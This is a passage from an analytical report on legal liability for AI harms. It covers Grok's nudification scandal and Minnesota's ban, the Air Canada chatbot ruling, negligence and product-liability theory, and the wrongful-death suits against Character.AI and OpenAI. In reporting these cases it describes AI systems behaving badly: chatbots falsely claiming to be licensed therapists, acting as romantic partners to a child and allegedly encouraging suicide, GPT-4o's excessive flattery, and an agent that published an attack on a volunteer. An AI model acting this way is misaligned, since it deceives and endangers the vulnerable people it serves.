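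### Free speech in Minnesota

xAI resisted most strongly in Minnesota, the first American state to ban nudification technology. MPR News (2026) reports that the state's law took effect on 1 August 2026. A company can face a penalty of $500,000 for each unlawful use, and the people shown can sue for damages, according to the same report.

xAI sued the state five days before the law took effect. It said it already prohibited nude deepfakes made without consent, and objected that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In its view, the ban was so broad that it might cover shirtless men and harmless pictures of people in swimwear. TechSpot reports its example of a business whose users made 100,000 unlawful images and which would therefore owe $50 billion.

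The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answered in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* that legislatures "are not powerless to stop the tools" that spread such images. It also argued that xAI had waited until the last minute to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. Judge Donovan Frank agreed that xAI had not shown irreparable harm. On 31 July and again on 4 September, he refused to suspend the law, without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment.

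xAI's argument is weak for the images that caused the scandal. It can hardly claim that its users need to undress strangers when its own rules forbid it. The argument is better for pictures near the line, because no filter is perfect and the penalty is enormous. Suppose that one image in a million slipped through and drew the penalty. That would cost xAI 50 cents on average for every image Grok made, which is probably more than it earns from one, so it would have good reason to block anything doubtful or to withdraw the feature. People who wanted a holiday picture of themselves at the beach would then lose something lawful.

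On 2 October a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Negotiators agreed to the ban on 7 May, partly in response to Grok.

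The EU ban covers AI systems sold for "nudification", or digitally undressing people, and systems sold without reasonable safety measures against it (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). The second part can apply to a general chatbot such as Grok, whose developer might otherwise argue that it never intended such images. Suitable safeguards include ways of detecting abuse (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

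The word "reasonable" partly addresses xAI's complaint that it can't stop every malicious user. A developer that has taken proper precautions should avoid liability even if someone occasionally gets around them, whereas Minnesota's penalty applies to each unlawful use. But the standard is also vaguer, so a company with good lawyers could argue for years about what was reasonable.

The ban also covers nudification apps with their own websites. The Digital Services Act does not, because it applies to platforms and search engines, though it does cover Grok as part of X. Companies that break the new rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, Tech Policy Press reports. Before the ban took effect, one national regulator told the site that the EU had not yet fully settled how national authorities and the European AI Office would divide enforcement.

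NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day into the ban, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the ban, but these sites are easy to find. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new prohibition when it had not finished enforcing its existing law against X. Her doubt is reasonable for Grok, but the existing law could not have reached most of those ten sites.

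### Threatened and imposed penalties

Ofcom and the Commission had not fined X over the images by early December 2026, so any influence they had on Grok came from the threat of a penalty, which was substantial. X's advertising revenue in 2025 was about $1.25 billion by one estimate, and 10% of that is $125 million. Minnesota's penalties would reach the same sum after 250 images.

It is hard to say how much the threats achieved in January. Ofcom's inquiry, the Commission's order, the public anger and the two national blocks, which were penalties already in force, all came within about ten days, and any of them could have prompted the restrictions of 14 January. However, X applied its location block only where the images were illegal. Embarrassment would have been a reason to block them everywhere, so X seems to have been calculating its legal risk country by country. As a result, women in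 countries without such a law got less protection from the same system.

The evidence from Minnesota is clearer. Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that xAI changed Grok in the state after the law took effect and before the September ruling. The scandal was seven months old by then and no court had found against xAI under the law, so the prospect of $500,000 penalties is by far the most likely cause.

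In late 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million after a two-year investigation into breaches that did not concern Grok's images. It did so partly because X's blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts to trust. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals for correcting the breaches (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). X is still asking an EU court to annul the fine. In September the United States government applied to support X in the case, and the Commission replied that making laws to protect its citizens was the EU's "sovereign right" (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

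The fine therefore seems to have helped correct the faults it punished, but slowly, and it caused a diplomatic quarrel. The image-editing feature appeared only weeks later, so the fine did not make X cautious in general. A company that has just been fined for one breach may still risk another, particularly if it expects the next investigation to take two years too.

Threats work faster than fines, but only while the company expects them to be carried out. The appeals court's decision in October suspended Minnesota's law, which lifted the threat there, at least for now. If xAI restores what it removed in Minnesota during the suspension, it will be hard to argue that the norm had much to do with the removal.

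## Air Canada pays for its chatbot's mistake, and the laws on who pays

Governments threatened xAI with penalties in the millions, but most people harmed by an AI system can only bring their own claim, often a small one. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer $812.02 because its website chatbot had misinformed him about a discount.

### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

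According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt paid full price both ways, applied for the discount on 17 November and was still emailing the airline on 5 February 2023, when he sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later an Air Canada representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, but the two sides could not agree, and Moffatt took the case to the tribunal without a lawyer.

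Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on it. Treating the chatbot as an employee would not have protected the airline either, because companies are generally liable for what their employees tell customers.

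Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, that he had reasonably relied on it, and that he had lost money as a result. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

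The award was $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Rivers made two $10 errors in his addition, both in the airline's favour. The fares and taxes he lists give damages of $670.88.

Air Canada took 89 days to admit the error, and the ruling came 460 days after the chatbot's answer. The ruling ordered the airline to pay but did not require it to change anything. Ars Technica could not find the chatbot on Air Canada's website that week, though the airline may have removed it before the ruling or for an unrelated reason.

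### Later rulings

*Moffatt* is an early decision by a small claims tribunal and doesn't bind any court. Air Canada also defended itself badly. For instance, it relied on terms in its contract with passengers without giving the tribunal a copy.

Later courts have also been unwilling to let companies blame their software, but not every ruling has found the company liable. Two weeks after *Moffatt*, a court in Kiel, Germany, held a business information service responsible for wrongly reporting that a company faced deletion from the commercial register, even though the service blamed its automated processing. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. She reasoned that Workday could count as the employers' agent but did not decide whether it had discriminated.

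OpenAI won a case in Georgia in May 2025 brought by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong, and the journalist had not believed the claim. Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

The two results are compatible because Moffatt had relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. Warnings will probably protect an airline less than they protected OpenAI, because an airline that offers a chatbot to answer customers' questions cannot reasonably expect them to disbelieve its answers.

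### When it is cheaper to do nothing

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes will want to prevent that harm if prevention costs less than the payments it expects. Herbosch (2025) explains in *Liability for AI Agents* that if prevention costs more, the company may prefer to let the harm happen and compensate the victims.

The condition can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that an incident leads to a successful claim, and *c* the cost of that claim to the company, including damages, legal fees and staff time. Prevention pays when

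*p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*c*ₙ > *B*

where *n* is the number of incidents and *B* is the cost of preventing them all.

Suppose an airline's chatbot misinforms 2,000 customers a year, and each loses $300. The airline could prevent this by paying someone $50,000 a year to check the chatbot's answers against the airline's policies. Most customers either never discover the mistake or decide that $300 isn't worth pursuing, so only one in 200 makes a successful claim. Each of those claims costs the airline $1,000.

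| | Calculation | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers' losses | 2,000 × $300 | $600,000 |
| Cost of prevention | – | $50,000 |
| Expected cost of claims | 2,000 × 1/200 × $1,000 | $10,000 |

The airline saves $40,000 a year by doing nothing, and its customers lose $600,000.

Prevention would save the airline money if more than one customer in 40 claimed successfully. Higher awards could have the same effect, but for the airline to bear the whole $600,000, each of the ten successful claims would have to cost it $60,000. No court is likely to award anything like that over a $300 mistake. A class action could help by combining many small claims into one. Minnesota's penalty of $500,000 for each unlawful image instead makes each successful claim extremely expensive.

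Courts use a similar comparison to decide whether a defendant was careless. Under the Hand formula, named after an American judge, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. This airline failed to spend $50,000 to prevent $600,000 of harm, so it was clearly negligent. But it could lose every case that reached a court and still save money, because the formula includes all the harm and the airline pays only for the harm that people claim for.

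The formula leaves out publicity. Newspapers in many countries reported Moffatt's case, and the embarrassment probably cost Air Canada more than $812.02. But newspapers are unlikely to cover the next hundred cases like it. Liability gives a company a stronger incentive if it can afford to pay and the harm is grave enough for nearly every victim to sue, as with the deaths over which families have sued.

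### What a claimant has to prove

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) imagines a hospital that uses an AI agent to schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The family could sue the hospital, which operates the agent, or the company that developed it. The table shows what the family would have to prove under three theories of liability in American law.

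| Theory | What the family must prove | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused the death | Showing that more care would have prevented this error |
| Product liability | The developer sold a product with a defect, and the defect caused the death | Showing that the error came from a defect |
| Employer-like responsibility | The agent was acting for the defendant, within its task, and did something that would have been wrongful for a person | Persuading a court to apply the rule to software |

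In a negligence claim, the hospital might be at fault for choosing an unsuitable agent or supervising it poorly. The developer might be at fault for testing the agent too little or failing to warn the hospital of its limits. Herbosch would expect more care from a hospital that understood those limits well, since it would have made an informed choice to rely on the agent.

A claim can fail for lack of proof of causation even when the developer was plainly careless. Suppose a carefully trained agent would make 10 fatal errors in a million schedules, and careless training raises this to 15. Carelessness accounts for a third of the deaths, but nobody can tell which ones. A claimant must show that carelessness was "more likely than not" the cause, so with no other evidence all 15 families would lose. Some courts avoid this result in medical malpractice cases by compensating patients for a lost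 chance of recovery. Under that approach, each family might receive a third of the full damages. Herbosch favours using such rules more widely for harm caused by AI.

Product liability doesn't always require proof of carelessness, but an AI system's mistake doesn't by itself prove a defect, because even well-made systems make mistakes. Courts usually ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The second test is close to negligence. A manufacturing defect, such as a badly fitted part, makes the producer liable even if it was careful. Herbosch suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would help the family if they could show the data was bad. Product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses like Moffatt's.

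The third theory extends the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. According to *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), courts could plausibly apply this rule to AI agents acting for their designers or users. The hospital could then be liable even if it had chosen and supervised the agent with care, just as it can be for a careless nurse.

Kolt (2026) supports part of this comparison in *Governing AI Agents*. Under the American law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, those who employ agents are also liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising them. Kolt thinks a similar rule would suit companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

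But Kolt warns against copying agency law too closely. Liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control the employer has, so operators could escape it by giving up control. MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to respond to people without asking first, might then have faced less liability than someone who read every post. Kolt would look instead at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. That seems a better test, although considering resources could make a rich company pay for harm that a poorer one was better able to prevent.

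Kolt also warns that large developers could leave specialist agents to smaller companies with less money to spend on safety, because agency law holds specialists to a higher standard of care. A scheduling agent built for hospitals, for example, might have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant doing the same job.

Legal scholars disagree about how far to go beyond negligence. Herbosch concludes that developers should ideally be liable without proof of fault, and operators only when they are careless. He makes an exception for systems that benefit people who don't pay for them, such as self-driving cars that reduce accidents for everyone on the road. For these, he would spread part of the cost across society, perhaps through compulsory insurance. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many AI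 products run. Neither approach would have much effect on the airline in the invented example, which was already negligent but faced too few claims.

### Whether the harm was foreseeable

Defendants in negligence cases are normally liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. The developer of the hospital's agent could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular scheduling error, because even its engineers don't fully understand how the model makes decisions.

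Herbosch thinks this problem is exaggerated. The law requires only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact error, and everyone knows that a scheduling system can delay an urgent operation. But he assumes that AI systems perform specific tasks with easily identified risks, and he accepts that more autonomous agents could change this.

The MJ Rathbun case already casts doubt on that assumption. The agent's operator told it to fix bugs in scientific software, and a personal attack on a volunteer is not an obvious risk of that work. But the same event was easy to foresee if it is described more broadly, as an unsupervised agent publishing something harmful. The outcome of a case may therefore depend on how broadly the court describes the harm.

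Abungu, a research affiliate of the Institute for Law & AI, wants to settle that question in advance for some cases. American courts can consider foreseeability when a judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care, and again when a jury decides whether the defendant breached that duty and whether the harm was too remote from the breach. He considers the duty decision the main obstacle, because a judge can dismiss the claim at that point, before a jury hears it.

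States differ on this. Oregon's courts effectively presume a duty. Iowa and Nebraska also presume one but let policy reasons defeat the presumption. New York's courts examine the facts of each case closely, which makes early dismissal more likely. Kentucky moved away from that approach partly because its judges had been dismissing too many claims.

Abungu proposes that courts treat any personal injury from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an autonomous agent as foreseeable when they decide whether its developer owed a duty. Misalignment means the agent pursues something other than what people intended. Under this rule, the family could take the case to a jury without proving that anyone could have predicted the scheduling error. The developer could still win by showing it had taken reasonable care.

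He justifies this by arguing that developers choose to make their systems unpredictable. They could use simpler and more transparent methods, such as decision trees, but prefer large neural networks because they perform better. He thinks developers should not benefit in court from a lack of understanding of their own systems that they chose to accept.

One could object that no decision tree can do what a modern AI agent does, so the more transparent alternative may not exist. Abungu concedes that some unpredictability may be intrinsic to such systems. A weaker version of his argument still holds, because a developer that can't make an agent predictable can decide not to offer it to hospitals.

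The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raise a different objection to removing foreseeability from the question of duty. They argue that people can't take precautions against harm they can't foresee. Abungu replies that liability may still encourage more transparent designs, and that compensating the injured matters too. A developer can also often measure how frequently its agent makes serious errors without knowing which patient will suffer one, and that rate is enough to work out the expected cost of claims and compare it with the cost of further testing.

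Kolt goes further than Herbosch or Abungu by doubting whether a foreseeability limit is appropriate at all for agents this unpredictable. Abungu would keep the limit at the later stages. His proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers, so it would not help Moffatt or Shambaugh, neither of whom suffered a physical injury.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) brings software under the European Union's rules on defective products. According to DataGuidance, AI developers count as manufacturers under the directive's preamble. The rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this date from 9 December.

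A claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The Directive makes this easier when the company holds all the technical evidence. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the company fails to do so. The court will also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

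These rules could help the 15 families in the causation example. If they proved that the careless training had made the agent defective, and the deaths were typical of that defect, the court would presume that the defect had caused them. To rebut this, the developer would have to produce evidence that ten of the deaths would have happened anyway.

The Directive also gives developers a reason to repair products already in use. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the defect comes from software under its control or from a missing safety update. A developer that learns of a dangerous fault and doesn't fix it therefore risks paying for the injuries that follow.

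Developers can still use unpredictability as a defence. A developer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. AI companies will probably try this defence, although it is harder to prove than that they failed to notice the defect themselves.

Distributors also have an incentive to keep track of who made a product. If an injured person can't identify a responsible company in the EU and asks the distributor to name one, the distributor has a month to answer before it becomes liable itself. A similar rule could have helped Shambaugh when he was trying to find MJ Rathbun's operator, but this one applies only to defective products and certain kinds of damage.

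The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It would not have covered Moffatt's overpriced tickets. A woman whose photograph Grok altered might have a claim if the experience made her ill, but not for humiliation alone. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may exclude some downloadable models.

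A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue over careless conduct, including an operator's careless use of a sound product. The European Commission's proposal of September 2022 would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October. In Europe, a family suing a hospital for poor supervision of a scheduling agent must therefore rely on national law, which may be less favourable to them than the rules for suing the developer.

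### California bars the autonomy defence

Under AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a very similar argument about its chatbot.

AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that the AI did it by itself, but the claimant must still prove negligence or whatever else the claim requires, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. A developer may therefore argue instead that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. That argument rests on much the same facts as the barred one, so AB 316 may achieve little in cases about unpredictable agents unless courts also take a broad view of foreseeability, as Herbosch and Abungu recommend.

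Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. States enacted almost 150 of these laws in 2025 alone, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A budget bill would have banned their enforcement for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft legislation that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so overriding AB 316 would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

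Courts could reject the autonomy defence even without AB 316. The Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's version of it in a single paragraph under ordinary negligence law, without relying on an AI statute.

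## Families sue Character.AI and OpenAI

Few people would go to court over a few hundred dollars, as Jake Moffatt did against Air Canada, but a family that believes a chatbot contributed to a child's suicide has much more reason to sue. Since October 2024, several such families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI. Thirteen months after the first suit, Character.AI closed its main feature to under-18s, and it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

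### The death of Sewell Setzer and his mother's suit

Character.AI is an app in which people chat with invented characters, including film heroes, celebrities and supposed therapists. Former Google researchers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in 2021. The company both developed the models and ran the app.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, had used Character.AI for months when he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders, Google and its parent company, Alphabet, on 22 October 2024 (Law360, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). She told a Senate committee that she was the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a child's suicide (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025).

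Garcia blames the app's design. She says the company built its characters to seem human and to hold children's attention, and that one of them presented itself to her son as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist. When he mentioned suicidal thoughts, it did not tell him to talk to a person, and the app had no way of alerting an adult. The norm is hardly controversial, since almost everyone would expect an adult who heard a child talk of suicide to get help.

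Nobody else was in these conversations to object. Even after Garcia sued, she could not read all of them, because the company treated her son's last messages as trade secrets and let only her lawyers review them.

### The ruling of May 2025

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the suit on 24 January 2025. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. On 21 May Judge Anne Conway let the claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability go ahead against the company, its founders and Google, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). She dropped Alphabet from the case and dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

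Product liability normally covers physical goods, and courts have disagreed about whether it covers apps. Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction nonsensical, arguing that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it shows people. He is partly right, because a complaint that characters seem too human is largely about their words. But a court can decide whether an app should have checked a child's age, or alerted a parent, without judging what the characters wrote.

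Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking an age check, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring one. That argument weakened a month later, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, though the ruling did not cover chatbots.

The defendants had also argued that users have a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot writes. Conway replied that she was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that a model's output is speech. Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong, because speech consists of words strung together. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, complains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that she gave the question only a cursory analysis, and notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

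Conway's reasoning about Google could affect many other companies. Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model, supplied cloud computing and helped integrate its models into the app. Conway held that, on those facts, a jury could treat Google as the maker of a defective component. Goldman worries that any developer whose model ends up in someone else's product could be liable for the harm it does, and that developers would respond by refusing to supply smaller companies.

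### Character.AI's changes and what came before them

Character.AI announced four main sets of protections for minors between the first suit and the end of 2025.

| Date | Change | Pressure shortly before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 October 2024 | Tighter limits on suggestive content for minors; a notice after an hour's use; a clearer reminder that characters are not real people | Garcia's suit, filed the same day |
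| 12 December 2024 | A separate, more cautious model for teenagers | A suit by two Texas families three days earlier |
| 25 March 2025 | Weekly reports to parents on a teenager's use | Nothing as close; the company had promised parental controls in December |
| 29 October 2025 | A two-hour daily limit for under-18s, then no open-ended chats from 25 November | A letter from 44 attorneys general in August; a Federal Trade Commission inquiry in September; California's SB 243 on 13 October; a Senate bill on 28 October |

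The timing of the first two changes strongly suggests that the lawsuits prompted them. But engineers could hardly have built all of the October 2024 measures in a day, so the company must have started earlier. It may have known that the suit, or the *New York Times* article about it, was coming. Before anyone sued, it had already added a pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a helpline.

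The October 2025 restriction has too many possible causes to attribute it to any one. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the company cited regulators' questions and recent news coverage. A company defending several lawsuits has good reason not to name them as the cause, since that might look like an admission. Conway's ruling in May had made the company more likely to have to pay, but the company announced the restriction five months later, after regulators had also become involved.

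SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, explains little of this last step. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It does not require companies to exclude minors, so Character.AI went much further than the law required. The Senate bill would have banned AI companions for minors, but senators had introduced it only a day before Character.AI acted.

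Liability probably had more influence than these dates show, because the regulators were responding to the suit. According to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), several states began investigating Character.AI after the 2024 suit. Garcia's complaint had made private conversations public, which affected the company long before any court could have ordered it to pay.

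It is harder to tell whether the changes worked. In her 2024 suit, Garcia complained of a chatbot that posed as a licensed therapist. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over similar behaviour on 5 May 2026, according to the law firm Wisner Baum. The state alleged that a chatbot called Emilie, presented as a "Doctor of psychiatry", had claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and given a false number. If the allegation is true, Character.AI had not reliably fixed a problem that Garcia had described in detail.

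### A settlement without a verdict

On 7 January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others, without announcing what they would pay. The court dismissed her case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In February two sets of lawyers were still arguing over fees from what Law360 called a pending settlement. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, dates the final dismissal to October, two years after Garcia sued.

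The settlement spared the family a trial and gave them some certainty. It also meant that no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's views on products and speech. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, therefore expects litigation to continue for a long time. Other companies learned that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss, and that this is enough to make it expensive, but they did not learn what they would have to do to win.

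Kentucky sued Character Technologies the next day, so settling with the families did not end the company's legal costs. It was the first suit brought by a state over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

### Whether lawsuits lead to blunt restrictions

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for everyone under 18, though most teenagers who wrote stories with its characters came to no harm. Critics of the lawsuits expect more such bans, because a company that could owe a very large sum for a rare harm may exclude everyone who might suffer it. A payment company liable for forged registrations might likewise refuse a whole group of agents, most of them lawful.

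Better safeguards might prevent most of the deaths, but a chatbot company can't be sure in advance. Excluding teenagers costs it the revenue they bring in but removes nearly all of the risk.

An age limit can also leave the fault in place, because the models stay the same for adults. One of the suits against OpenAI concerns a 23-year-old. An age limit also depends on knowing who is a minor. The Kentucky Attorney General's Office argues that Character.AI lacked effective age checks and that its restriction was not a complete ban. Under-18s could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters.

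Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, welcomed the restriction, saying he had not seen a company "take responsibility in this manner" in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. Garcia's answer to the objection is that Character.AI and Google could have built the product with safeguards and crisis protocols, as she told the Senate. She also asked Congress to require safety testing and age checks. On this view, Character.AI chose a broad restriction because it had launched the product without more targeted ones.

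That reply seems right about Character.AI, which added most of its protections for teenagers only after families sued. But it is less reassuring about the next company, because a careful developer can't know when it may safely admit teenagers if courts never say which safeguards are enough. The settlements leave that question open. A statute such as SB 243 at least specifies some of what operators must do.

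### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The family claims that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible. In its answer to the court in November 2025, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use. Those terms require under-18s to have a parent's permission and forbid users to get around safety measures. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT the way OpenAI had designed it to work.

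OpenAI's argument about its terms is weak as a matter of norms, whatever its force in law. People expect products that teenagers use to be reasonably safe even for teenagers who break the rules, because some always will. The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, but they also support the family's case. If ChatGPT could detect the danger that often, OpenAI could have programmed it to end the conversation or alert someone.

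Causation will be difficult to prove. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. Some of them would die by suicide whatever a chatbot wrote, so each family has to show that ChatGPT made the difference in their own case.

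OpenAI changed ChatGPT quickly after the Raines sued. On the day of the suit, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls, and it released them on 29 September, 34 days after the suit. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive a warning if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI also began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer, and announced a system for estimating users' ages. In October it reported that, by its own measurement, an updated model gave unsatisfactory answers in mental health conversations 65% to 80% less often.

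Liability explains much of OpenAI's speed after the suit, though the company may already have been working on some of these features. More than five months passed between Adam's death and the parental controls, most of them before the suit. When it was filed, Garcia's case had been public for ten months and Character.AI had offered reports for parents since March, so a lawsuit against a competitor evidently did not persuade OpenAI to act quickly.

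Seven more suits followed in California on 6 November 2025, including the one over the 23-year-old graduate student from Texas. They accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite warnings that it was dangerously flattering, the fault that had already led to the rollback in April. The cases against OpenAI were ongoing in January 2026, according to Fortune. OpenAI can afford to pay any damages because, unlike Character Technologies, it has tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue.

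### When the defendant cannot pay

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The operational problems were probably decisive. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites a declaration by the chief executive that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million in any month. Salaries and benefits cost about $2.5 million a month more. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company considered legal costs a contributing cause, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

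A company with so little money is largely "judgment-proof", meaning that it could not pay the damages a court might award. The economist Steven Shavell showed in a 1986 paper that such a company has too little incentive to be careful. The deterrence formula in the Air Canada example assumed that the airline could pay every claim. If *H* is the harm from an accident, *A* is everything the company owns, and a precaution costing *B* lowers the probability of the accident by *d*, the precaution saves the company money only when

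*d* × min(*H*, *A*) > *B*

Suppose a fault in a chatbot could cause $200 million of harm, and a $2 million safety programme would lower the probability from 5% to 3%. The programme prevents $4 million of expected harm, so it is worth having. But a company with $50 million can't lose more than that, so the programme saves its owners only $1 million in expected losses, and they do better without it.

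The incentive weakens as the company runs low on money. By August 2026, Character Technologies was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Its owners had little left to lose in court, because creditors would probably take most of what remained whether or not the families won.

Yet the company restricted minors in 2025, when it was already losing money, so being nearly judgment-proof did not make it indifferent to lawsuits. One likely reason is legal fees, which a company has to pay long before any verdict. It may also have wanted to attract investors or a buyer, who would pay less for a business that kept getting sued.

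Legislators can reduce the problem by requiring insurance or a minimum amount of capital, as in the proposals for registering AI agents. Courts can reduce it by holding a richer partner liable, and Google was such a partner in Garcia's case. In August 2024, two months before the suit, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders. Much of that money reportedly went to Character.AI's shareholders, and plaintiffs can't normally recover what a company has already paid out to its owners. If Conway had dropped Google from the case, as she did Alphabet, the families would have had to seek compensation mostly from a company heading for bankruptcy.

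### What the buyer takes on

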